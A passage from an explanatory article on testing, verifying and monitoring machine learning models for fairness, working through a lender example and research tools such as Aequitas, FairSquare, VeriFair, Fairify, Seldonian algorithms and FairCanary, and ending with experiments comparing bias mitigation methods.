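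Finding no failures doesn't prove there are none. If a model fails for one generated person in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing the problem. A guided search will usually do better, but it can concentrate on inputs where the model doesn't fail and miss those where it does. Only the formal proofs used in verification can rule failures out.

### Applicants who could not exist

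A random generator can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. ADF keeps each value within its permitted range, which prevents an age of 200 but not an impossible combination of values. No such person exists, so a failure on that input harms nobody, and fixing it may waste effort.

The lender can check how much this matters by running the same test on real applicants. If changing the group alters 20 decisions among its 1,000 test applicants, the failure rate is 2%, compared with 7% among generated people. The rate among real applicants could also be higher than 7%, because they may cluster near the approval threshold, where a small difference in score changes the decision.

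Tests on real applicants shouldn't entirely replace tests on generated ones, though. Galhotra and colleagues point out that limiting a test to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. For example, if the lender has had few self-employed applicants under 25, its records may not include any whom the model treats differently. Generated applicants can reveal the problem before more such people apply. The lender could run both tests and have a loan officer review a sample of the failures found with generated applicants.

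### Known answers and planted faults

Comparing pairs can't catch a mistake that the model makes on both inputs. If the model refuses a creditworthy applicant under both group labels, the pair passes. The catalog by Voria and colleagues therefore includes tests that compare each prediction with a known correct answer, which serves as the oracle. The lender could test the model on 100 past borrowers from each group who repaid, expecting it to approve them all. At its current true positive rates, the model would approve about 85 from group A and 65 from group B.

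This test exposes a problem that changing the group column might miss, but it relies on recorded outcomes, which may be missing or biased.

The catalog also lists mutation testing as a way to detect the causes of unfairness. In fairness research, mutating usually means altering an input. The lender could take a refused application from group B and change the district, savings and job one at a time. If only changing the district reverses the decision, the lender has found a likely proxy to investigate.

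In software engineering, mutation testing means planting a fault in a program to see whether the tests detect it. The lender could check its fairness tests this way by making a copy of its model that subtracts 0.05 from every score in group B. If the copy passes, the tests are too weak to trust. The same method works on the code that prepares data and trains the model. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), testers can examine this code as well as the finished model.

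### Comments and prompts

Text has no column for a person's group, so testers swap words that refer to groups. They rely on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a known change in the input. For example, replacing one nationality with another in an online comment shouldn't change whether a program rates the comment as toxic.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia comments with two types of neural network. They swapped the ethnic group mentioned in each of 1,000 comments, which changed the first network's rating of 117 comments and the second's rating of 52. ADF then replaced a few other words with similar ones in the comments that had passed, and found another 166 failures for the first network and 142 for the second.

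Swapping words in text is harder to get right than changing values in a table. "Black" can be a race or a color, and no list of terms covers every way of referring to a group. A swap can also produce nonsense, such as a man describing his pregnancy. The original comments are real, and each further replacement makes the text less realistic.

Tests of language models in hiring use the same relation, with resumes that differ only in signs of race or gender. Karvonen and Marks's results show that the prompts need to be realistic, because a model that is biased in use could pass a test suite of only short, artificial cases. Removing one sign at a time, as the Japanese hiring study did with names, can then help locate the cause of the bias.

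Language models also complicate testing because they often give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model recommends a candidate 80% of the time. Two runs on the same resume will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, so counting changed answers would suggest serious bias where there may be none. The tester should run each version of the resume many times and compare the recommendation rates.

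### Retraining on the failures

A team can add the failures found in testing to the training data and retrain the model. Udeshi and colleagues warn that adding all of them is likely to backfire, because the generated inputs don't resemble the real population. Aequitas instead adds increasingly large random samples of the failures and stops when the estimated failure rate no longer falls.

In their experiments with six models that predict income from census data, retraining reduced the failure rate by 43% on average. The rate fell from 0.48% to 0.03% for a decision tree, but only from 8.8% to 6.7% for a random forest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported an average reduction of 57% with ADF on three tabular datasets. On the census data, the failure rate fell from 10.9% to 2.3% for age and from 9.8% to 6.2% for race.

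Labeling each added person is difficult. The two versions of an invented applicant should get the same label, but nobody knows whether that applicant would repay. Udeshi and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several models, although the models could all have learned the same bias.

A more basic objection to retraining is that deleting the group column would immediately reduce the failure rate to zero. Retraining achieves only part of this, less directly, and neither method guarantees a smaller gap between real groups. After retraining, the lender would have to measure the model's accuracy, selection rates and true positive rates again.

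The case for retraining is stronger for text, where references to a group can appear anywhere. On toxic comments, retraining fixed an average of 60% of new failures, though ADF generated both these and the training cases. Certified training, which limits how much a word swap can affect the output, fixed 61% without first searching for failures.

### Testing in research and at one company

Most research on detecting unfairness calculates overall fairness measures rather than searching for individual failures. *Software Unfairness Detection in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2026), a mapping study of 67 papers published between 2010 and 2025, found that 57% tested fairness by calculating measures such as statistical parity. Another 25% used synthetic data, and 13% used adversarial tests, which deliberately look for discriminatory cases. (The study's classification isn't entirely reliable,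 because its abstract and results disagree about the most common level of testing.) So when a team says it has tested a model for fairness, it may only have compared group averages.

Fairness testing can be even less systematic in practice. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 22 people at a large South American software company. They worked on four AI projects, covering sign language translation, predictive models for the energy sector, language models in education, and facial recognition.

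The participants mostly tested for fairness in improvised ways. They tried people with different skin tones, checked whether the data was balanced, altered images, and adjusted models after feedback from users. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little involvement from professional testers. Several participants said that pressure to deliver quickly had limited their testing. Some hadn't checked how their models would respond to large changes in the data, such as different lighting.

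The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes and covered one company, so they can't show how common these habits are or how many failures the improvised tests missed. Participants also complained that they lacked specialized tools. Themis and Aequitas had been publicly available for years, but both generate rows of a table, so they are little help to a team testing sign language translation or facial recognition.

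## Verification and validation: establishing how fair a model is

Before launch, the lender has to decide whether its finished model is fair enough to use. It can estimate the gap between groups from data, look for the causes of the gap, or prove that the model has a particular property. These tasks need different methods, and none of them changes the model. If the model fails, the lender can block the launch or send the model back to another stage for repair.

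### How precise a measured gap is

The lender's model approved 306 of 360 repayers in group A and 104 of 160 in group B, so the measured equal opportunity difference is 0.20. Another 1,000 applicants would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is

√(0.85 × 0.15/360 + 0.65 × 0.35/160) = 0.042.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 0.12 to 0.28. The lender requires the gap to be at most 0.05, and the whole interval is above that limit, so the model fails.

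With a test set a tenth the size and the same rates, the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.46. That range includes both zero and a huge gap, so the test could not distinguish between them. A finding of "no significant difference" would mostly show that the team needs more data. The size of the smaller group usually affects the margin of error most. Adding 100 repayers from group B to the original test would cut the margin from 0.083 to 0.069, while adding 100 from group A would cut it only to 0.081.

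Separate checks by group and by sex can also miss a gap that appears only when the two are combined. Suppose another model approves these repayers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 80% |
| Group B | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80% |
| Total | 80% | 80% | 80% |

This model has no gap by group or by sex, yet it rejects 30% of creditworthy women in group B and 10% of those in group A.

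Checking every combination can quickly leave too few people in each. Two groups, two sexes and ten age bands make 40 combinations, so the lender's 520 repayers would average 13 in each. If the true positive rate in one of them were 0.65, its interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.91.

More comparisons also produce more false alarms. Even if a model had no gaps, 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level would turn up at least one "significant" gap 64% of the time. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the lender's interval for its gap of 0.20 widens to between 0.07 and 0.33. Limiting the number of comparisons in advance also helps. In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) compare each subgroup with the majority, so 40 subgroups require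 39 comparisons instead of the 780 possible pairs.

Repeating a single comparison causes the same problem. If a lender checks the gap after every 100 new applicants and stops as soon as the model passes, the model is more likely to pass by chance than if the lender checked only once. Bastani and colleagues use wider intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks.

### Choosing a measure and a minimum

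One practice in the catalog by Voria and colleagues is to set a minimum level of fairness that a model must meet for each group. The lender requires a true positive rate of at least 0.80. The 95% interval for this rate is 0.81 to 0.89 in group A and 0.58 to 0.72 in group B, so only group A meets the minimum.

The lender also has to choose whether to compare the groups by a difference or a ratio. It approves 85% of repayers in A and 65% in B, a ratio of 0.76, which is only slightly below the 0.8 of the "80% rule". But it refuses 15% and 35%, so a creditworthy person in B is 2.3 times as likely to be refused. The difference is 20 points for both approvals and refusals. But differences can make gaps between small rates look harmless. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only one point, even though people in the first group are twice as likely to get a loan.

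### Finding the causes

One practice in the catalog is to consider what the data means socially. For example, a lender might treat the number of times an applicant has moved as a measure of stability. If landlords evict people in group B more readily, that number also reflects how landlords treat them. No statistical test can determine whether the lender should use such a feature.

Under the same practice, Voria and colleagues suggest approximating a model with one that people can interpret. The lender could train a small decision tree to imitate its model's decisions and see which features the tree uses. It should check how often the tree matches the model in each group. A tree that matches 95% of decisions in group A and 80% in group B matches 89% overall, but it fails to match one in five decisions in group B, the group that the lender is worried about.

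Slicing is more direct. The team divides the test data by some feature and measures the gap in each part. Suppose the lender slices its repayers by whether they earn part of their income in cash:

| Repayers approved | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With cash income | 12 of 30 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Without cash income | 294 of 330 (89%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The overall gap of 20 points shrinks to 9 among people without cash income and disappears among those with it. Much of the gap therefore arises because the model treats cash earners badly and group B has more of them. But the slices are small, and the margin of error on the zero gap is about 21 points, so the lender can't conclude that the model treats cash earners in both groups alike. A team that searches hundreds of slices should also use new data to confirm what it finds.

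Causal dependency analysis traces how group membership affects the decision. The causal graph ends with the model's decision, rather than with the recorded outcome as in data preparation, and the team can change an input and observe the result. Bastani and colleagues describe a version that allows influence through approved features, such as education in a hiring decision. The lender could set the income input for each group B applicant to a value typical of similar people in group A. If this raised B's selection rate from 35% to 50%, income would account for 15 points of the 28-point gap, leaving 13.

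Voria and colleagues' examples of "formal validation" in the catalog are leave-one-out cross-validation and "regression strategies for testing", neither of which amounts to proof. In the first, the lender would train 1,000 models, each on all but one of its 1,000 applicants, and test each model on the person left out. This makes good use of scarce data, but the result is still an estimate, and it describes the training method more than the particular model the lender will use. The second phrase could mean statistical regression or rerunning old tests after a software change, and neither proves anything about inputs the team hasn't tried.

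Once the lender has a likely cause, it can choose where to make the repair. The cash-income result suggests a repair in data preparation, such as adding bank deposits as a feature.

### Three meanings of proof

Researchers have built tools that try to prove a model fair. FairSquare comes from Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, VeriFair from Bastani and colleagues, and Fairify from Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*. They prove different things:

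| Tool | Property | Inputs covered | Largest neural networks tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairSquare | One group's rate of favorable decisions is above a set fraction of another's | A population described by a program | Two hidden units |
| VeriFair | The same, with a tiny chance of error | Random draws from such a population | 16 million parameters, including the network that simulates the population |
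| Fairify | Changing only the sensitive attribute never changes the decision | Every combination of feature values within set ranges | A few hundred neurons |

FairSquare takes as input the decision program and a population model, a second program that generates random people. Each possible person is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the decision rules mark out the region of people who get the favorable decision. FairSquare fills this region with boxes, whose probabilities are easy to calculate, to get a lower bound on the rate. Boxes outside the region give an upper bound. It keeps adding boxes until the bounds show whether the ratio is above or below the limit.

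Albarghouthi and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring program that never uses ethnicity. It hires people from the top five colleges and people with enough experience to make up for their college's rank. In the population model, minority applicants attend colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare proved that the program hired minority applicants at less than 90% of the rate for others. Giving experience five times as much weight raised the ratio of the two rates above 90%.

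That repair shows that proving a model fair can establish little about its usefulness. In Bastani and colleagues' version of the example, college ranks average 25 with a standard deviation of 10. Under that distribution, the original program would hire about one applicant in six, and the repaired one more than five in six. Much of the gap closes because the repaired program hires nearly everyone.

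In their main experiment, Albarghouthi and colleagues used their verifier, FairSquare, to test 13 small income-prediction programs, each with three population models. A program counted as fair if its rate of high-income predictions for women was more than 85% of the rate for men. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 cases, finding 21 fair and 11 unfair. Six programs passed when the population model treated all features as independent but failed when it included realistic correlations. Several of the decision trees were unfair even though none used sex as an input.

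VeriFair uses sampling instead of geometry. It draws simulated people, runs the model on them and stops when the interval for the ratio lies entirely on one side of the limit. Bastani and colleagues set the chance of a wrong verdict at one in ten billion. This costs less than it might seem. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any sample size, estimating a rate to within ε with error probability δ takes

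n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

people. For ε = 0.02, that is about 4,600 people when δ is 5% and 29,600 when δ is one in ten billion. (VeriFair's own formula also allows for repeated looks at the data.)

VeriFair settled all 39 of FairSquare's problems, each in under 200 seconds. Its largest test was of a network that recognizes sketches of dogs. To pass, the network had to recognize sketches from other countries at no less than 85% of the rate for American ones. VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 simulated sketches to determine that the network failed, with a true ratio of about 59%. When the researchers set the limit at 59%, VeriFair had not finished after 96 hours, because no practical sample can distinguish a ratio from a limit that is almost equal to it.

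### Proofs about individual decisions

Themis tests a model on randomly generated people to see whether its decisions change when a person's sensitive attribute changes. Fairify tries to prove that no one's decision would change in this way. It gives a constraint solver two copies of the neural network, and the solver searches for two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute but receive different decisions. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the network is fair in this sense.

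Neural networks are hard to verify because each neuron can be on or off, which gives a network of only 23 neurons about 8.4 million possible patterns. Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, divides the input space into boxes, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within a box, many neurons can never switch on, so Fairify removes them before running the solver.

The evaluation of Fairify covered 25 networks for bank marketing, credit and income tasks. Without Fairify's steps, the solver settled only one network within 30 hours each. Fairify settled 19 within 30 minutes each, and three more when given an hour and smaller boxes. All 22 had at least one violation, so Fairify did not certify any network over its whole input space.

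The results for individual boxes are more informative. In one credit network with 23 neurons, Fairify found violations in 195 of 201 boxes. In another with 24 neurons, it found violations in two and certified the other 199. Both networks count as unfair, but a lender could use the second for applicants in the certified boxes and send the rest to a loan officer. For the income networks, Fairify reached less than 5% of the boxes in 30 minutes.

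Some violations may also involve people who will never apply. For example, Fairify found one between two 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week. Developers can restrict the proof to a more relevant population, such as people with a bachelor's degree or doctorate. They can also make the property stricter, such as by requiring the same decision for people whose ages differ by up to five years.

Newer work often proves fairness only locally, around particular people rather than across the whole input space. On the Adult dataset, the FairNNV tool in *NNV3* (2026) proved for 87% to 89% of the people tested that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the model's prediction, taking less than a second per person. If the attribute has two recorded values, running the model twice would answer the same question. The proof is more useful when other features can also vary slightly, but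 the certified share fell as the permitted variation grew. FairNNV doesn't yet certify group fairness.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) notes that verifying a model does not improve it. The paper instead aims to train networks with certified individual fairness, which moves the work back to model building.

### Algorithms that can return no model

A different approach builds the final check into the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user writes down a measure of unfairness, a limit and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. The algorithm then works in three steps:

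1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate model that is accurate and likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unfairness. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the lender's limit on the equal opportunity difference is 0.05, and a candidate model has a measured gap of 0.02 with true positive rates near 0.85. With 1,000 applicants in the second part, the margin of error is about 0.07, so the upper bound is 0.09, which exceeds the limit, and the algorithm returns no model. With 10,000 applicants, the bound falls to 0.04, and the algorithm returns the candidate.

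That calculation assumes that the measured rates follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian. A strict version could use Hoeffding's inequality, which would raise the bound for 10,000 applicants to 0.08, and the lender would then need about 42,000 applicants to pass. According to the earlier preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), strict algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical.

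In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Ordinary methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05 and always returned a model, according to the researchers' explanatory page, UMass' *AI Safety*.

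The researchers also predicted which students would have a grade average above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five without significant loss of accuracy. Fairlearn, which implements the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, violated at least one of them. Fairlearn always has to return a model, so the comparison favors algorithms that don't have to.

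The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unfair model, and returning no model counts as a success. If 100 lenders use the algorithm with δ = 5% and only ten get a model, five of those ten models could be unfair without breaking the guarantee.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) points out that an algorithm that always returns nothing is perfectly safe but worthless. The paper extends the approach to transformed data, with a guarantee meant to hold for any model later trained on that data, even one designed to discriminate. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a Seldonian algorithm cannot control a model that someone else has trained. A lender that buys its model could still use the third step as a test and reject a model that fails.

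### What a certificate leaves out

A fairness proof that uses recorded outcomes inherits their errors. In the earlier example of unequal debt collection, a tool that relied on the lender's records would certify that the model satisfied equalized odds, even though the true gap was 12 points.

VeriFair's one-in-ten-billion chance of error applies only to the simulated population, which can differ from the real one if the population model is wrong. Suppose the lender's model assumes that 37.5% of repayers in group B have cash income, as in the sliced test data, when the real share is 60%. The group's real true positive rate would be 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.56, not the estimated 0.65, and the real gap would be 0.29, not 0.20. Simulating more applicants would only make the wrong estimates more precise. A lender that builds its population model from approved borrowers risks this error.

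The certified property may also be the wrong one. Like Themis, Fairify can miss discrimination through proxies, and FairSquare can miss unfair treatment of individuals that cancels out in the group rates. A proof that the health care program predicted cost fairly would not have shown that it was fair about health. Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not address harmful behavior the user never considered.

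## Maintenance: monitoring, retraining and effects over time

A model that passes its final check can become unfair after launch, because the mix of applicants and the conditions in which they repay keep changing. In the maintenance stage, the team monitors the system in use and decides when to change or withdraw it. The lender can see how its decisions affect people only at this stage, and mostly for the applicants it approved.

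Researchers have written little about maintenance. It appears in only six of the 135 studies behind the catalog by Voria and colleagues. Black and colleagues, who sorted about 300 papers by stage, also found that researchers had neglected deployment and monitoring. The catalog lists three practices:

| Practice | What the team does | Example for COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature standardization | Rescales or otherwise transforms features | Transform the numeric values of the sensitive attribute |
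| Outcome analysis | Studies the deployed model's results to decide how to improve it | Collect predictions, edit the unfair ones for Black people and retrain |
| Multiple datasets | Pools data from several sources | Balance the number of people in each ethnic group |

Standardizing features and pooling datasets are data preparation steps repeated during maintenance. Pooling is also risky when the datasets define outcomes differently. If the lender buys records on group B from a company that declares a default after 30 days instead of 90, the new rows will make group B look less reliable than it is. Only outcome analysis is specific to maintenance, and the example given for it assumes that someone knows which predictions were unfair.

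### How monitoring works

The lender could monitor its model in six steps:

1. Record every application, score and decision, along with the model version and any change a loan officer made.
2. Add each applicant's group and, later, whether each borrower repaid.
3. Calculate a fairness measure over a window, such as the latest 1,000 applications.
4. Raise an alarm if the measure exceeds its limit by more than chance would explain.
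5. Look for the cause, which might be a software fault, a new mix of applicants or a change in who repays.
6. Fix the fault, adjust the threshold, retrain the model or withdraw it.

A monitor that measures the gap in selection rates over the whole history, without a window, may barely register a recent change. If the gap is 0.05 for the first 10,000 applicants and 0.28 for the next 1,000, the overall gap is only about 0.07. But short windows are noisy. The margin of error on a gap of 0.28 is about 0.06 with 1,000 applicants and about 0.19 with 100. Ferrara warns that a fixed limit leads to false alarms for small groups and missed gaps for large ones, so the alarm should account for the number of people.

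### What each measure can detect

A distribution shift is a change in the population or in how features relate to outcomes. Suppose group B's base rate rises from 40% to 55% while the model's error rates stay the same. B's selection rate becomes 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.425, so the selection-rate gap with group A falls from 0.28 to 0.205, even though a creditworthy person in group B is as likely to be refused as before.

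The opposite can also happen. Suppose the base rate stays at 40% and the model still approves 140 people in group B, but its features have become less informative, so only 88 of them would repay instead of 104.

| Situation in group B | Gap in selection rates | Share of B's approved applicants who repay | Gap in true positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 0.28 | 74% | 0.20 |
| Base rate rises to 55% | 0.205 | 84% | 0.20 |
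| Features become less informative | 0.28 | 63% | 0.30 |

A monitor that tracked only selection rates would report an improvement in the second row and no change in the third.

The lender knows its selection rates immediately. Once loans fall due, it also learns what share of approved applicants repaid. But it can't calculate true positive rates from these records. The only applicants it knows repaid are ones it approved, so the calculated rate would be 100% in both groups and the gap would always be zero.

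The lender could estimate the real gap by approving a random 10% of the applicants its model refuses and counting each of them as ten people. In the worked example, this would add about 37 defaults per 1,000 applicants. Such experiments are harder to defend in other settings. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of deciding bail by a coin flip.

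### Checks built into the program

*Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) puts the fairness rule in the code. Above the function that makes decisions, the programmer writes a requirement, for example that one group's selection rate be more than 0.8 times another's. After each decision, the program updates its counts and the range that probably contains the true ratio. Once the whole range is below 0.8, the program reports a violation and can stop making decisions.

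The researchers tested the program on simulated people and a classifier that predicts high or low income. The rule required the rate of high-income predictions for qualified women to be more than 0.9 times the rate for qualified men. The true ratio was about 0.7, and the program needed about 8,000 decisions to report a violation with 85% confidence. When the researchers changed the classifier to lower the ratio to about 0.6, the program needed about 3,800 decisions.

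A lender with 1,000 applicants a month would wait eight months for the first of those warnings. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky reply that a large company can make thousands of decisions a day, and that developers can investigate as soon as the estimate stabilizes, before the violation is certain.

The program can also check whether similar people receive different decisions by comparing each new person with everyone who came before. In the same test, about 45% of pairs with similar education received different predictions, while the limit was 5%. This is weak evidence about fairness, since people with the same education can differ in many other relevant ways. The method doesn't cover equalized odds, which requires true outcomes.

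A monitor that runs constantly has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees. A pointwise guarantee of 95% means that each interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value, while a uniform guarantee means there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals, including future ones, contain it. If the lender calculated a separate 95% interval from each week's applicants, it should expect two or three of the 52 intervals each year to miss the true value. A uniform guarantee is therefore better for automatic alarms, although its intervals are wider.

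Henzinger and colleagues report tighter estimates than Albarghouthi and Vinitsky for most of the measures they compared, and their monitors processed each new observation in less than a millisecond. But both methods assume that the underlying process stays the same, which is a problem for a tool meant to detect changes. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky suggest discarding old observations as new ones arrive. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that supports such windows of recent observations, plots the measures over time and marks each violation. When a window contains few people, the user can pull the estimate toward an expected value to make it less erratic.

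### Comparing scores before outcomes arrive

If the lender has to wait a year for repayment records, it can compare the groups' scores in the meantime. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2021), in *FairCanary*, propose a measure called quantile demographic drift. The monitor ranks the people in each group by score, divides each group into the same number of equal-sized bins, and calculates

gap in bin b = average score of group A in bin b − average score of group B in bin b.

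This can reveal differences that don't show up in averages. In the earlier example, where group A's scores are split between 0.9 and 0.1 and everyone in group B scores 0.5, two bins give gaps of +0.4 and −0.4.

Ghosh and colleagues simulated a model that predicted salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, a software fault recorded women with postgraduate degrees as having only a lower degree. The average gap between women and men went from $156 in women's favor to $8,677 against them, and the monitor correctly identified education as the main cause. (By the researchers' own description, the fault should have lowered women's average by only about $4,000, so the simulation may have differed from it.)

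They also tried two standard measures at three salary thresholds. Statistical parity difference triggered no alarms, and the ratio of selection rates triggered an alarm at only one threshold. This is partly because the alarm level was lenient. At the $100,000 threshold, the statistical parity difference moved from 0.01 to −0.08, but the researchers had set the alarm at 0.20.

Comparing scores can't show whether the scores still predict repayment. If the features became less informative but group B's scores stayed the same, quantile demographic drift would not change. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using the metric alongside measures that depend on outcomes.

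### Human reviewers

In many systems a person makes the final decision, so the lender should monitor both that person's decisions and the model's. Reviewers can narrow or widen a gap between groups. If loan officers approved half of the creditworthy applicants the model refuses in each group, the gap in true positive rates would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. If they approved 36 of the 54 such applicants in group A but only 8 of the 56 in group B, the gap would rise to 0.25.

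The evidence from deployed systems is mixed. In the health care study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors' decisions offset only a little of the scores' bias against Black patients.

Access to a human reviewer can also be uneven. Baumeister and colleagues examined the Google Play Store's moderation decisions from December 2025, which Google must report under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Throughout the month, software made more than 90% of the decisions about content in English and Italian. For German, the share often dropped below 80% but came close to 100% on weekends. The researchers suggest that a shortage of fluent moderators may explain such differences. The data don't show whether people made better decisions than the software, so it is unclear which users were worse off.

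### Retraining and feedback loops

The main remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the model on newer data. Ghosh and colleagues note that retraining too often wastes resources, while waiting too long lets performance decline. Retraining produces a new model, and earlier fairness results may not apply to it, as Upstart's outside investigators found. A lender should therefore repeat its fairness checks on every new version.

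Retraining can make an error permanent if the model's decisions determine what data the team collects. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Danielle Ensign and colleagues on such feedback loops in policing. Police watch neighborhoods with high recorded crime more closely, and so they record still more crime there.

Suppose two neighborhoods have equal crime, but past records show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol records ten crimes wherever it goes. If they divide the patrols in proportion to past records, the new records will again show 60 and 40. If they send every patrol to the neighborhood with more recorded crime, the new records will show 100 and 0. In both cases the new records seem to confirm the prediction that one neighborhood has more crime, so comparing the prediction with those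 records would not reveal the error.

Lending has a similar loop. If the model wrongly refuses self-employed people in group B, the lender never sees them repay, so retraining on the lender's own loans can't correct the mistake. The random approvals used for monitoring would break the loop by showing whether these applicants repay.

### When a fairness rule harms the people it should help

A loan also changes the borrower's future. Liu and colleagues model this by assuming that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change is

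75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only when p is above two-thirds.

With these numbers, both of the fairness rules in the worked example would lower group B's average score:

| Lending policy for group B | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Average change in score across the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present model | 104 | 36 | +6 points |
| Equal opportunity, with a lower threshold for B | 136 | 84 | −6 points |
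| Statistical parity, with the best possible choice of applicants | 160 | 92 | −4.5 points |

Equal opportunity gives loans to another 32 people who repay and benefit, but also to 48 who default and end up worse off.

Liu and colleagues ran simulations with the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered Black people's average score. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on their scores as maximizing profit, which did not lower them. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that neither fairness rule caused a decline.

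Liu and colleagues used real scores but assumed how they would change. They modelled only one round of lending and assumed that a refusal has no effect on an applicant's score. They also show that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. As an alternative, they suggest choosing the policy that most improves that group's scores within a limit on lost profit.

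Valdrighi and colleagues used the same source of credit data to ask when a fairer policy also turns out better for the lender. In their model, the lender minimizes

(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is the weight it gives to fairness. The researchers then recalculated the loss and unfairness of each policy after its decisions had changed people's scores. They assumed that a default lowers a score by 150 points and a refusal by 50, and that a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns.

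They first defined unfairness as the refusal rate of the group that the lender refused more often. Under this definition, every λ below a certain level was a poor choice, because a fairer policy reduced the lender's later loss without raising the later refusal rate.

| Score gained by repaying | Values of λ that a fairer policy beats | Threshold for Black applicants at the upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
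| 37.5 points | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 points | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 points | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change in any of these cases.

The lender's advantage disappeared when the researchers defined unfairness as the difference between the groups' refusal rates. The lender could then reduce unfairness by refusing more white applicants, and its later loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

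These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. With Valdrighi and colleagues' costs, the lender breaks even on an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. An applicant with a 75% chance is a slightly bad risk today, but if repayment adds 75 points, a loan will raise their score by about 19 points on average. Approving such applicants can benefit both sides, but lowering the threshold much further leads to more defaults and lower scores. Valdrighi and colleagues also assume that a refusal lowers the applicant's score, which strengthens the case for lending. If a refusal lowers it by 50 points, a loan is better for the score of anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying.

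A model's accuracy can improve even as the people it assesses become worse off. In one simulation, credit scores could only fall, and only after a default. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, it approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their scores dropped. The model's accuracy then improved because it correctly refused more of these people. The equal opportunity measure can be misleading in a similar way. If being refused makes creditworthy people less able to repay, they no longer count as wrongly refused, and the measure improves although they are worse off. Monitoring should therefore also track what happens to people, such as changes in their credit scores.

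When a team replaces a model, it can use records of the current model's measured effect on each person. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes using such data to train a new model to be as accurate as possible while keeping its later effects on people within set limits. But these records cover only the decisions that the current model made, so a lender, for example, would still have to estimate how the people it refused would have fared with a loan.

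## Interventions at different stages compared in experiments

A team that finds a gap between groups can often choose among interventions at different stages, such as reweighting the training data, adding a constraint to the learning algorithm or adjusting the finished model's thresholds. Several experiments have compared such methods to see which one narrows the gap with the least loss of accuracy.

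The amount of research on each type of method is a poor guide to which type works best. One large experiment favored post-processing, the least studied type. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed, 212 use in-processing, 123 use pre-processing and 56 use post-processing, with some overlap.

### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared 17 versions of 12 methods. They used eight tasks, each pairing a dataset with one sensitive attribute, such as the Adult dataset with sex. They applied the methods to seven models, four of them neural networks, and repeated each combination 50 times.

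On average, the interventions significantly improved fairness in only 46% of cases. They did so in 59% of cases when fairness was measured by statistical parity difference, and in 24% when it was measured by the gap in overall error rates. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases. Fairness and predictive performance both got worse in a quarter of cases.

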